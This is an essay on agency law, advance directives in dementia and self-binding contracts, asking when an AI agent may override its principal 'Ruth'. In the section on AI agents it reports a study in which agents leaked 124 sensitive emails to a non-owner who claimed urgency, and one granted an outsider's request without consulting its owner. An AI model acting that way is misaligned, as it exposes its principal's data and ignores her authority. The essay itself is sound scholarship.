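At common law, an agent's authority ended when the principal lost capacity. The rule follows from the idea that an agent can do only what the principal could do herself. The Restatement still ends authority for incapacity, but only once the agent has notice that the principal's loss of capacity is permanent or that a court has found her to lack capacity. So even if Ruth's panic on the phone deprived her of capacity for twenty minutes, her bookkeeper would keep his authority to pay the electricity bill.

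Under the old rule, a power of attorney was useless for managing the affairs of someone who had become incapacitated, which is when many people need one most. *The Virginia Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (Hook and Johnson, 2009) traces how the states changed this rule. In 1954, Virginia became the first state to let a power of attorney survive the principal's incapacity if the document expressly said so. Such a document is called a *durable power of attorney*, and all fifty states now have statutes that provide for it.

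The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model statutes for the states, later reversed the default in its *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006). Under the act, a power of attorney is durable unless it expressly says otherwise. The drafters assumed that most people want a durable power partly to avoid having a court appoint a guardian.

| What happens to the principal | Ordinary authority | Durable power of attorney | Power given as security |
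|---|---|---|---|
| She revokes | Ends when the agent has notice | Ends when the agent knows | Continues |
| She permanently loses capacity | Ends when the agent has notice | Continues | Continues |
| She dies | Ends when the agent has notice | Ends when the agent knows | Continues if the secured duty does |

A durable power is an unusual kind of agency because the principal may no longer be able to give instructions or judge how the agent is doing. The agent's authority then rests on a decision she made in the past. If he does badly, someone else may have to step in, and the law on who can do so has changed. Under NCCUSL's earlier model act, a court-appointed guardian of her property could revoke the power just as she could have. Under the 2006 act, the agent's authority continues unless the court itself limits or ends it. NCCUSL explains this rule as deference to the principal's choice.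 The rule also discourages people from seeking guardianship merely to get around the agent and gain control of a vulnerable person.

Once the principal can no longer instruct her agent, he must follow her reasonable expectations as far as he actually knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. NCCUSL connects this order to the preference for substituted judgment over best interests, so property law and medical ethics agree on it. The act doesn't cover health care, where separate statutes govern how patients revoke their directives. The agent must try to preserve the principal's estate plan only if that is consistent with her best interest, including her need for support. If Ruth had planned to leave her house to her son, that plan wouldn't necessarily stop the agent from selling it to pay for her care.

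Under the act, a power of attorney doesn't expire merely because time has passed. A newer one revokes an older one only if it states that it does, even if the two are inconsistent. This seems to reverse the maxim that a later law repeals an earlier one, but it addresses a different risk. Someone who gives one agent broad authority over her property may later authorize another to close a single sale in a distant town, without meaning to dismiss the first. Someone who uses several AI agents could easily be in the same position.

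A principal can also make a power of attorney begin only when she becomes incapacitated, and she may name the person who decides whether she is. If she names nobody, a physician or, in some states, a licensed psychologist can decide. In a 2002 survey that NCCUSL cites, 23% of responding lawyers said their clients preferred such delayed powers, while 61% said their clients preferred powers that took effect immediately. Ruth could write her payment rule in a similar way, telling the agent to refuse large transfers once a friend she names has confirmed in writing that she can no longer manage her money, rather than to ignore her whenever she objects. That would leave her free to buy the car, though it would be too slow to help during the phone call.

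Death ends even a durable power of attorney, but not necessarily at once. An agent who acts in good faith without knowing that the principal has died still binds her heirs. A bookkeeper would probably hear of Ruth's death within days, but an AI agent that runs on a schedule might keep paying for her magazine subscriptions for months, until somebody tells it or the account runs out of money. Her wishes for her property after her death belong in a will.

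### Can an AI system be an agent in the legal sense?

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, and the law doesn't treat software as a person. Ruth's AI agent can't be sued and has no money to pay damages. Legal scholars therefore argue mainly about how much of agency law is useful for AI systems anyway.

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts use intent as a tool for assigning blame and managing risk, and have never treated it simply as a description of someone's mental state. Courts often infer or impute it. So the law can use existing doctrines, including agency, to attribute an AI system's conduct to the people behind it without first settling whether the system has a mind.

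Desai and Riedl also draw on agency law but think that applying it directly is not the best way to manage AI agents. They treat it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for ways to do both in software. A human agent who wants to keep his job has a reason to stay within his authority, but an AI agent may not need such a reason if the interface it uses to reach the bank rejects unauthorized transfers. They also argue that developers should train AI agents on something like the duty of loyalty, which they find missing from current computer science.

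In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Noam Kolt uses agency law mainly to diagnose problems, such as an agent that knows more than its principal or whose loyalty is in doubt. He expects the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and legal enforcement to work less well than they do with people, and says they may all fail when an agent acts very fast and nobody can interpret its decisions. A reviewer of his article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, asks whether it makes sense to speak of loyalty in software when the problem may just be a sloppy prompt or bad programming.

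Cheong, Hua and colleagues make the most thorough objection in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. Agency law presupposes that a principal controls her agent, but an AI agent's behavior also depends on the companies that train the model, host it and build the product around it. Ruth can't see or change most of what those companies do. Cheong and colleagues also argue that AI agents can't fulfill an agent's duties, including obedience. They cite a study in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive data after someone other than the owner described the request as urgent. In another case, an agent recognized that it should consult its owner before granting an outsider's request, but granted it without doing so. The threat of liability also can't deter a system that has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose.

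Other scholars accept part of this diagnosis but still see a role for the law. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, agrees that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with the hidden parties behind an AI agent, but wants to adapt it rather than abandon it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, O'Keefe and coauthors propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons.

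Cheong and colleagues are persuasive about enforcement, since a duty of obedience does little for Ruth if her agent often breaks it and nobody can hold it accountable. But their objections don't undermine the rule on revocation, because that rule depends on facts about the principal. Ruth can dismiss a bookkeeper because he acts in her name and with her money, and she can dismiss software that does his work for the same reason.

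Divided control does make revocation harder to carry out. A bookkeeper who hears "stop all payments" knows this includes the ones he set up last month, but an AI agent's scheduled jobs may run on a server owned by a company Ruth has never heard of.

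## Do earlier wishes keep their authority once a person has changed?

Ruth's durable power of attorney stays in force after she loses capacity because she decided in advance that it should. This is easy to accept if she would still agree, but much harder if an illness has changed what she cares about. Philosophers have argued for about forty years over whether her earlier wishes should prevail in that case.

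Many discussions of this question use the same woman as an example. The neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik met Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease, when he was a medical student. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and did not seem to remember people's names. Firlik described her as "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known, though he had expected little of such a life.

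In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had once signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she ever developed dementia, and that she now needs such treatment (recounted in Carter, *Advance Directives*, 2022). Hawkins's *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* (2014) describes a similar case in which the patient has pneumonia, which often kills if untreated but responds well to antibiotics. If Margo has pneumonia too, treatment would burden her very little, and her directive is the only reason to withhold it.

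Margo's contentment is not typical. Hawkins warns that many people with Alzheimer's disease are often frightened or anxious, and she doesn't claim that living on is always best for them. Philosophers concentrate on happy patients because their earlier wishes conflict most sharply with their present lives.

### Dworkin's argument from autonomy

One reason to respect a decision that seems bad for the person making it is that people usually know their own interests better than others do. *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986) calls this the *evidentiary view*. Under this view, Margo's present choices carry little weight because dementia has damaged her judgment. Her earlier directive also carries little weight, because people are poor judges of what will be good for them in circumstances they have never encountered.

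Dworkin rejects this view because we also respect choices that people think are bad for themselves. Many smokers believe they would be better off quitting. A patient may refuse treatment she needs so that somebody else can have it. If others should leave these people alone, it can't be because these people are protecting their own welfare.

Dworkin prefers the *integrity view*, on which autonomy matters because it allows people to shape their lives according to their own values. They need the general capacity to see a particular decision as part of a whole life, but they don't have to use it well. This capacity is broader than the capacity to make one particular decision. A woman with mild dementia may still have it if her choices are fairly stable and roughly in character. Dworkin thinks that once serious dementia has destroyed it, respect for autonomy gives no reason to follow her present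 choices, although her caregivers must still act in her interests.

The integrity view protects decisions like Margo's, because she signed her directive while she could still think about her life as a whole and was deciding what kind of life it would be.

An opponent could reply that autonomy concerns only what a person wants now. To test this, Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later weakens and asks for one. After an accident, he is about to die and pleads for blood. Dworkin would let him have it, for either of two possible reasons. The document may have been only evidence of what the man wants, and his plea is better evidence, or the plea may be "a fresh exercise of autonomy" that replaces his earlier decision. The two explanations give different results if the accident has also deranged him.

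| The Witness when he asks for blood | If the document is only evidence of what he wants now | If only a competent change of mind can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear-headed | Give it | Give it |
| Clear-headed, but certain to regret it tomorrow | Give it | Give it |
| Deranged | Give it | Withhold it |

Dworkin believes that a transfusion would violate the deranged man's autonomy, at least if he would later recover his senses and be appalled. His later regret can't be the whole explanation, because Dworkin would give blood to the clear-headed man even if he would regret it later. The difference is that the deranged man never changed his mind while he was still in charge of his life. The same is true of a patient with dementia who never withdrew her directive.

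Dworkin accepts that this has "austere consequences". If a patient pleads for treatment that her earlier directive rules out, he holds that respecting her autonomy requires her doctors to refuse. They may find refusal inhumane and have other good reasons to treat her, but in his view treating her would still go against her autonomy.

The argument also covers only decisions that the patient actually made. Suppose Margo had signed nothing, but her friends all agreed that she would have hated to live this way. Dworkin would not count that as precedent autonomy, because a person's right to shape her own life does not include a right to have others make choices for her that fit her character.

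### Dworkin's argument from Margo's own good

Someone who accepts all this might still think that antibiotics would be better for Margo, so that her doctors must choose between her autonomy and her welfare. In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin denied that the two conflict in her case. He distinguished *experiential interests* from *critical interests*. Experiential interests, such as Margo's interest in the pleasure of painting, are interests in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests, such as a parent's interest in her child's success, are interests in what one values becoming a reality.

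Hawkins reconstructs the rest of his argument in roughly these steps:

1. Margo's directive came from a considered judgment about what makes her life good, so it expresses a critical interest.
2. At her stage of the disease, she has only experiential interests and can't form new critical ones.
3. Critical interests matter more than experiential interests to how well a life goes overall.
4. Satisfying a person's critical interest can be good for her even if she never knows about it or feels any satisfaction.
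5. Following the directive is therefore better for Margo, on balance, than treating her.

Dworkin gives some weight to the patient's present feelings, including distress at the thought of dying, but thinks the older wish outweighs them. Hawkins points out that this application of the fourth step is unusual. Philosophers normally illustrate the step with people who never learn of the benefit, such as someone whose wish comes true after she has lost touch with everyone involved. The patient in Hawkins's case, however, has told her caregivers that she is afraid of dying, and she would notice that she was ill and that nobody was treating her.

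### Can a wish still count after she has lost it?

In 1986, the law professor Rebecca Dresser objected that treatment decisions can affect only the present and the future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her view is that a surrogate must do the best she can for the patient as the patient is now. It may be unfortunate that Margo's earlier wishes go unfulfilled, but nobody can now improve the life of the woman who held them.

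Defenders of Dworkin reply that only experiential interests lose their force when a person stops caring about them. There is no point in giving a grown woman the doll she longed for at six if she would no longer enjoy it. But if a sailor loved his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he has died. Dworkin also held that the critical interests of Margo, who has dementia, remain hers, and remain her most important ones, as long as she is the same individual, even though she can no longer take an interest in them.

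The boat example is weaker than it looks, because preserving the boat takes nothing from the dead sailor, whereas honoring Margo's earlier wish would take away everything she now enjoys. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) concludes that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy her life and take part in it.

Hawkins goes further and denies that past desires ever help to determine what is good for someone now. Competent adults often get what they wanted after careful thought and find that they are no better off by their own standards. So the fact that Margo was competent and reflective when she formed her old wish does not guarantee that it is a good guide. Hawkins concludes that antibiotics would be best for her patient, but she takes no position on whether the directive should prevail anyway out of respect for autonomy. If she is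 right, Dworkin's second argument fails but his first may survive, and doctors face the conflict between autonomy and welfare that he hoped to remove.

In *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, Vogelstein rejects the first argument. He imagines Jane, a proud and fiercely independent woman who didn't want to be remembered as someone who had "withered away". She repeatedly told her family and friends that she would rather die than live with severe dementia. Now she has it, and she enjoys games and television and seems to have no concept of dignity left. Vogelstein argues that respecting a person's autonomy means honoring her current competent desires. Jane has no such desire that treatment would satisfy or frustrate, so he concludes that her autonomy is not at stake and her welfare should decide the matter.

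One objection is that we honor the wishes of the dead, who no longer have desires. Vogelstein replies that a will is a special case because its author, while still alive, gives other people a conditional right to property. He also thinks that people can owe the dead respect without owing respect for their autonomy. For example, it is wrong to desecrate a grave even if the person in it never thought about the matter.

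John Davis, a defender of precedent autonomy, argues that ordinary cases of lost desire can't show that Jane's earlier desire has expired. Suppose a man used to want to attend every Red Sox game but would now rather spend time with his family. His old desire carries no weight. In ordinary cases like this one, however, a new competent desire has displaced the old one, and nothing has displaced Jane's.

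Davis shows that our intuitions about ball games don't settle Jane's case, but that doesn't give us a reason to let her die. Dworkin's best evidence was the deranged Witness, but Vogelstein can explain that case differently, because he holds that delirium, like sleep, usually leaves a person's deeper desires intact. If so, the Witness still has his religious convictions, and withholding blood respects a desire he has now. Dworkin would answer that the man is awake and asking for blood. Still, the example shows much less about a patient whose convictions are permanently gone.

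### Values and choices that survive dementia

Other critics accept that competent people have a special authority over their lives but deny that Margo has lost it. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska disputes the claims that people with dementia can't form critical interests and that they have no capacity for autonomy.

According to Jaworska, the capacity for autonomy that Dworkin describes combines the ability to hold values with the ability to put them into practice. Alzheimer's disease can destroy one before the other. A patient whose short-term memory is failing may be unable to plan a visit to her sister, yet still be convinced that family matters. Carter explains that Jaworska looks for three features to distinguish such a value from a mere desire. The patient thinks she is right to hold it, her sense of her own worth depends on it, and it matters to her apart from any experience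 it brings her.

Suppose a woman refused in advance to have her life prolonged if she developed Alzheimer's disease, because she valued her independence so highly. Now she has the disease and no longer cares about independence, but she cares about her family and wants to go on living among them. Jaworska would follow her present values and have her surrogate work out what they require.

Dworkin could respond that these values aren't genuine. Carter develops this reply with the example of a man who expresses strange new values while on a powerful hallucinogen. Nobody should hold him to them once the drug wears off. But dementia doesn't wear off, and Margo will never look back and disown what she cared about while she was ill. The drug example therefore supports waiting, which isn't an option for Margo.

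Jaworska's argument allows a patient's earlier values to regain their authority once she can no longer value anything. Firlik's description doesn't show whether Margo values her painting in this sense or simply likes doing it.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin sets the threshold lower. She holds that a central point of autonomy is to let people control their own experience by making choices, and that this control deserves protection in anyone who can still exercise their will. Margo meets this threshold whenever she chooses to paint. Defenders of the higher threshold answer that acting on one's values is far more important than acting on a passing preference, so the earlier self, who could act on values, keeps its authority. *Advance decisions in dementia* largely sides with Shiffrin, arguing that patients have some right to make their own choices now because doing so gives them a "sense of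 liberty".

Shiffrin's argument is most convincing for choices that Margo understands, such as what to paint or when to go for a walk. It applies less clearly to treating pneumonia, because Margo may have no view about antibiotics, and being happy is not the same as choosing to be treated. A patient who says she is afraid to die comes much closer to making a choice. A patient who physically resists, as in a Dutch euthanasia case, presents a different problem.

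### Is she still the same person?

Dworkin assumes in all his arguments that the woman who signed the directive and the woman who paints are the same person. On one influential theory of personal identity, a person survives only while there is enough psychological continuity, through memory and character, between her earlier and later selves. Severe dementia might break that continuity, and the directive would then be one person's instruction to let another die. Dworkin rejected the theory but conceded that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if identity doesn't survive dementia.

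Dresser raised this objection in 1986 as well. The objection is strongest if the later patient is a new person, since nobody may run another person's life. But it is doubtful that dementia ever produces a new person. It seems more likely to leave someone without the abilities that philosophers associate with being a person, such as self-awareness and planning.

David DeGrazia argues that losing those abilities needn't mean ceasing to exist. If human beings are fundamentally conscious minds of some simpler kind, Margo could stop being a person, in the philosophers' sense, and still be the same individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that this doesn't preserve the directive's authority on the psychological theory, because a change large enough to end personhood may well end identity too.

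Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defend the directive even if the original patient has ceased to exist. They agree that it would have no force over a successor who was a person. But if the successor is not a person, they give the earlier self "something like a property right" over her, much as people have a say in what happens to their corpses. The comparison is hard to accept because the successor, unlike a corpse, can still enjoy activities such as painting.

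The identity objection also has awkward implications outside medicine. If Margo no longer existed, the woman in her room would have no obvious claim to Margo's savings or health insurance, and caregivers who paid the woman's bills from Margo's account would be spending someone else's money. The objection might also apply to healthy people, such as Derek Parfit's young Russian nobleman, who asks his wife to regard him as a different man if he ever loses his ideals.

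Jeff McMahan avoids these results by separating identity from concern. People normally have a special concern for their own past and future, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls *prudential concern*. McMahan argues that this concern should weaken as the psychological ties between two stages of a life weaken. Margo may be the same individual before and after dementia, yet have little reason at either stage to feel this concern for the other. So her earlier interests don't automatically become important interests of hers today.

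McMahan sides with Margo's earlier self, though one might expect him to conclude that her doctors should treat her. In his own example, a woman who has devoted her life to creative intellectual work learns that she has early Alzheimer's disease. He gives priority to her long, unified and rational life over the short period that follows it, partly because he thinks a patient with severe dementia has no strong interest in continuing to live.

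Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, finds this inconsistent, because if weak psychological ties reduce the earlier woman's stake in the later one, they should reduce the authority of her directive to the same extent. DeGrazia suggests that a person can strengthen her stake by seeing the later stage as part of her own life story. But prudential concern is supposed to be required by reason, not adopted at will. Including a stranger in her life story wouldn't give her a prudential reason to care about his pain.

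Jaworska, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, questions how McMahan weighs the two sets of interests. A few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, while the present patient's survival is at stake. The case for treatment would be stronger if the earlier woman had only a mild preference to die, perhaps to avoid complicating her relations with relatives she cared little about. Once the decision depends on comparing interests, there is no general rule in favor of the earlier self. A surrogate would need to know how much the instruction mattered to the person who gave it and how much the patient would lose if it were followed now.

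### Can healthy people judge a life they haven't lived?

Before she became ill, Margo could not have known what her life with dementia would feel like or what treatments would exist. She may have imagined constant confusion and shame. Even Firlik, a medical student, had the wrong impression until he met her. Dresser (2004), in *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, warns more generally that healthy people may undervalue life with illnesses and disabilities they have never experienced.

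Failing to foresee one's future is a different problem from changing one's values. A woman can predict her future accurately and later stop caring about what she predicted, or keep her values and find that she predicted badly. If she wrote her directive to avoid misery and she isn't miserable, following it would defeat her own purpose.

Better information would not resolve every case. Hawkins deliberately describes a patient who knew that dementia progresses slowly and that some patients are happy, and who still didn't want her life to end with a period of dementia. The patient's doctors can't dismiss her wish as a mistaken forecast, because she wasn't predicting how she would feel. The foresight problem seriously weakens directives based on fear of suffering, but it has much less effect on those based on a conviction about what makes a life good.

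Replacing the patient's prediction with someone else's judgment is also risky. Dresser cites evidence that relatives underestimate the quality of life of elderly family members, and she would therefore limit what families may refuse. Refusing antibiotic pills for a patient with mild dementia who still enjoys many activities and relationships would be unacceptable. Refusing major surgery or chemotherapy for a patient with moderate dementia is a much closer case, since the patient may suffer through the treatment without understanding or remembering why. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser, 2018) also supports limits on directives, because of the weaknesses of advance decision-making and society's duty to protect people with disabilities.

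### Recent work on authentic preferences

More recent writers have tried to replace the contest between autonomy and welfare with a question about which preferences are really the patient's own. Carter thinks Dworkin was already asking this, but was wrong to judge a preference's authenticity by its consistency with a whole life, because few lives are that consistent. At eighteen, Carter was sure that life would be incomplete without a career in music, but lost that conviction after growing up and realizing how bad the band was. Either a coherent life can absorb changes like that, in which case it can also absorb dementia, or almost nobody has a coherent life.

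Carter borrows a different test from the philosopher John Christman, under which a preference is authentic if the person would not feel deeply alienated from it when she reflected on it. Margo can't reflect in this way, so Carter proposes that the people deciding for her do it instead. They should imagine the present Margo, with her dementia and her daily contentment, and add only the ability to reflect. They shouldn't ask what she would have thought before her illness, because she lacked essential information then. Carter concludes that this imagined Margo would want to live and would feel alienated from her directive.

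However, a Margo who could reflect on her life as a whole might recover her old objections to living this way. Carter admits that this is conceivable but sets it aside because the real Margo shows no sign of such concerns and will never be free of dementia. That seems too hasty. She may lack those concerns only because she can no longer think in the way that used to produce them, and the test restores that ability.

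The method works better for interpreting a directive than for overturning one. A directive based on several reasons can remain valid when one of them no longer applies. Suppose Margo had also signed an order refusing cardiopulmonary resuscitation. If her only reason was that she didn't want to live with dementia, Carter would be tempted to overrule it. But if she had also written that resuscitation rarely works on frail people and that she wanted to die in peace, the order should stand, because the procedure can break ribs and nothing suggests that her attitude toward pain and risk has changed. Similarly, if a patient once refused a treatment because it would probably make her incontinent, her doctors should assume that she still feels that way unless she has shown otherwise.

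Hirsch (2023) considers patients who are not fully autonomous but can still express what is important to them. She calls these expressions "pre-forms" of autonomy and thinks they deserve protection as something more than ordinary desires. Her position is close to Jaworska's, but it doesn't require claiming that a confused patient is fully autonomous.

### A capable principal who has changed her mind

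Dworkin gives earlier wishes more authority than any of his critics do, but even his account gives an AI agent no reason to overrule Ruth. When she asks to pay the car dealer, she is clear-headed and in charge of her life, so her request is a new exercise of autonomy that replaces what she said a year ago. On his account, this would be true even if the agent could confidently predict that she would regret the car by the weekend.

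The agent isn't justified in overriding Ruth just because the purchase is out of character. She has been careful with money for fifty years, and the integrity view seems to favor a consistent life, but Dworkin leaves it to competent people to decide how much consistency they want. Schwan helps to explain why by separating a concern for *authenticity* (whether a choice fits a person's commitments) from a concern for *sovereignty* (whether she controls what is hers to control). A surprising purchase may raise a doubt about authenticity, but the money is still Ruth's. Carter's method doesn't support the agent either, because it is meant for patients who can't reflect for themselves, and Ruth can.

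Dworkin's argument fits Ruth's case poorly even when she is frightened on the phone. She may be unable to weigh this one transfer, but his argument requires that she has lost the general ability to run her life, and twenty minutes of panic doesn't destroy that. A better reason for the agent to hold the money is that the stranger on the phone is lying to her. Dworkin says that competent adults are free to make poor investments, provided that nobody deceives them.

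Ruth's rule ends with the clause "even if I later tell you otherwise". The Jehovah's Witness included a similar clause in his document, but Dworkin would still give him blood if he asked for it while thinking clearly. Someone who thinks people can bind themselves in advance will disagree with Dworkin about the Witness, and will need a different argument to hold Ruth to her clause.

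## Can people bind themselves against their own later objections?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) describes a young Russian nobleman who tries to do with his land what Ruth does with her money. He will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. In middle age he does change it, asks her to revoke the document, and tells her he releases her from the promise.

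According to Parfit, most of us believe that people of sound mind can always waive a promise made to them, whatever the promise says. Orders work the same way. If a general tells his troops to attack at dawn "and to disregard any later contrary order", and later orders a retreat, they should retreat. If someone promises a friend never to give her cigarettes, the promise may still be binding when she begs for one, but only because addiction clouds her judgment.

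The nobleman's judgment is not impaired. Parfit thinks that the nobleman's wife can still plausibly refuse him if she regards the young man and the landowner as two successive selves with only weak psychological ties between them. The young man told her that his ideals were essential to him and that she should think of him as gone if he lost them. She made the promise to the young man, so only he could release her, just as nobody could release her from a promise to help a friend's children once that friend had died.

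Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, points out that this argument also undermines the gift. If the landowner is a different self, the young man was giving away somebody else's land, and Parfit's own account suggests that people can commit only their present selves. The wife has lived through the same twenty years, so she too may be a new self, one who never promised anything. And if her husband's change of ideals is like a death, she is now his widow, and the document gives no power to a widow. The argument about the widow may seem legalistic, but the one about the land is hard to answer, because the more the two men differ, the less right the younger one has to dispose of the older one's property.

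The philosopher Christine Korsgaard would treat the earlier and later selves as one agent. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, she supposes for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes her identical to the person who will have her body in the future, but argues that she still has practical reasons to regard that person as the same agent. One reason, as *Practical Identity and Practical Principles* (2019) explains, is that nobody can carry out a rational plan of life without thinking of herself as one person over time. If so, the nobleman is a single agent who has changed his mind, and his wife answers to only one husband. *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (Anomaly 2008) argues that Kantian replies of this kind fail.

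Ruth's agent doesn't need to settle that dispute. Parfit's argument depends on a deep change in the person, and Ruth wants a car but has not lost her ideals since last year.

### Self-command

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a reason for binding oneself that doesn't depend on becoming a different person. His *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) opens with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick* in which three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith burns the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Ahab clearly begs them not to, and until the iron touches him he knows exactly what is at stake. Schelling expects everyone to agree that the sailors were right to ignore him.

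In *The intimate contest for self-command*, Schelling (1980) says only that people sometimes act *as if* two selves took turns in command. Normally we want our later preferences to prevail, so a traveler who expects to want the late movie asks for a hotel room with a television. But she may instead ask for a room without a television because she knows she will want to watch the movie. Schelling also describes how banks helped customers restrain themselves with Christmas savings accounts, some of which paid less interest than ordinary accounts. Customers accepted the lower rate because the bank made it awkward to withdraw their money before November.

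Anyone who helps has to side with the person at one time against the same person at another. Schelling first thought the sailors were clearly right to hold Ahab down, since in Ahab's place he would thank them afterwards. Then he imagined them telling the grateful patient that his other leg was infected too, and wondered whether the patient would take back his thanks. As a boy, Schelling had resolved to go to bed with one blanket too few, to toughen himself for Antarctica. Each night he made the decision while warm, then woke up cold and cursed his earlier self for it. Schelling concludes that he can't weigh an hour of extreme pain against years of life, and that when he favors holding Ahab down he is simply taking sides.

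When a person's preferences change over time, economists usually judge welfare by the preferences of the earliest self. Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, report that critics find this unfair to the later selves. They show that this standard can agree with one that counts every self, provided the person makes enough decisions over time, and that three are enough in some applications. The result is therefore more useful for a savings plan, which involves repeated decisions, than for a case like Ahab's.

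Childbirth raises the same problem in a less extreme form. Suppose a pregnant woman tells her doctor to refuse her anesthesia during labor, however much she begs, and she later begs for it. *The Ulysses contract in obstetrics* recommends that staff respect choices women make before labor. But it concludes that a woman's choices during labor, when they are clear, should supersede her earlier ones, even though labor reduces her ability to decide and communicate. If the staff use her birth plan to refuse her pain relief, they take away the control over her care that the plan is meant to give her.

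Schelling describes a patient allergic to anesthesia who signs a request, before witnesses, that her operation continue no matter how vehemently she later asks the surgeons to stop. He expects the surgeons to honor it. She may be in no more pain than the woman in labor and at least as articulate. But if the surgeons stop halfway, she could end up worse off than if they had never started, whereas the woman in labor stands to lose an experience she had hoped for.

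Experience also affects how much weight an earlier instruction deserves. A woman who tells her doctor before her first labor to ignore any later request for anesthesia can only imagine the pain, so if she changes her mind, she may have learned something. Her instruction deserves more weight if she has already given birth twice and regretted the anesthesia both times, though it still doesn't follow that the doctor should refuse her.

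The law rarely helps people bind themselves. Schelling observed that American law enforced promises to other people but not *vows*, which are promises to oneself. A guest at a weight-loss resort could agree to pay nothing unless the staff kept him there, but they couldn't legally hold him once he asked to leave. Similarly, a power of attorney can be irrevocable only if it protects somebody other than the principal.

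### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

Psychiatry provides the main exception. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder has had four manic episodes. Each began with several nights of almost no sleep, and each time she refused treatment until she had spent her savings. While she is well, she signs a self-binding directive that lists these warning signs and consents to hospital admission and medication when they appear, even if she refuses them then.

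*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, explains how a self-binding directive differs from an ordinary psychiatric one. A patient can write an ordinary directive alone, but a member of her treatment team must also sign a self-binding one. She can change her mind about it while she is well, but she can't revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it. The directive has to make clear what triggers it, and somebody has to decide whether the trigger has occurred and when the compulsory treatment should end.

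The Netherlands has had legal provisions for self-binding directives since 2008 and updated them in 2020, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). A Dutch declaration sets out when compulsory care should begin and what it may include, but a court must still authorize the care.

Virginia's Health Care Decisions Act instead lets a patient authorize a surrogate she has named to approve treatment over her later protest. When she signs, a clinician must attest in writing that she can make an informed decision and understands what this clause will do. The surrogate can use the power only if the attending physician and a second examiner both find that she has lost that ability, but a single physician can end the override by finding that she has regained it. In Germany, advance directives are binding in mental health care,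 but no law deals explicitly with directives that a patient can't revoke during a crisis.

The first large survey of patients on this subject found strong support. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analyzed a questionnaire that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in late 2017. Of those who completed it, 932 reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder. One question asked whether it was a good idea for someone to state that they want their advance care plan respected during an episode of illness "even if they no longer agree with it". In response, 719 people (77%) answered definitely or probably yes, 90 (10%) answered definitely or probably no, and 120 (13%) chose neither.

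The researchers then studied the reasons 565 of these people gave. Of the 463 supporters among them, 411 wrote that illness distorts their thinking. One had given staff permission to detain them and explained, "It gives back the power to me." Of the 65 opponents, 26 wrote that a person's thinking during an episode can be valid, and 33 had practical worries, such as the directive going out of date. One opponent enjoyed being manic, found it productive, and expected that a psychiatrist would press for hospital treatment anyway.

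These numbers probably overstate how many patients would sign. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and before answering they read that "some people think" such statements are a good idea. The question also didn't mention force. A respondent could want doctors to respect her plan without picturing nurses holding her down. Many respondents did have relevant experience, though. Of those who gave reasons, 62% had been in the hospital for their mental health and about a third had been detained there. The later Dutch and German studies are qualitative, so they can't show how common this support is elsewhere.

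### Coercion, mistaken triggers and unequal power

Once people can bind themselves, others can demand that they do. Schelling recalls a Los Angeles judge who offered a mother convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of prison if she agreed to sterilization. In the survey, one opponent described a controlling family and a fear of lasting commitment. Virginia's written attestation can establish that a patient understands what she is signing, but it may not show whether her husband pressured her to sign. A private conversation with someone who gains nothing from the directive would be a better check.

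Even a check on capacity has drawbacks. Gergel and colleagues criticize a Louisiana law that requires a clinician to certify the capacity of anyone writing a directive for mental health treatment, but not of anyone writing one for physical treatment. They cite evidence that people with bipolar disorder tend to understand their illness well between episodes. But some check is necessary, because a directive may come from the self it was meant to restrain. Schelling worried that Mr. Hyde might use the law to bind Dr. Jekyll. For example, a patient in the early stages of mania could sign a directive that forbids anyone to medicate her.

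Staff may also act too soon. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that people who design these contracts usually mean them to apply when the patient is most likely still legally competent. But most of the survey's respondents assumed that staff would override them only after they had lost the capacity to decide about treatment. Waiting until then is much easier to defend, since no one overrules a capable adult, but help may come late, after the savings are gone. Describing the individual patient's warning signs in detail and using an examiner from outside the treatment team both reduce the risk of error.

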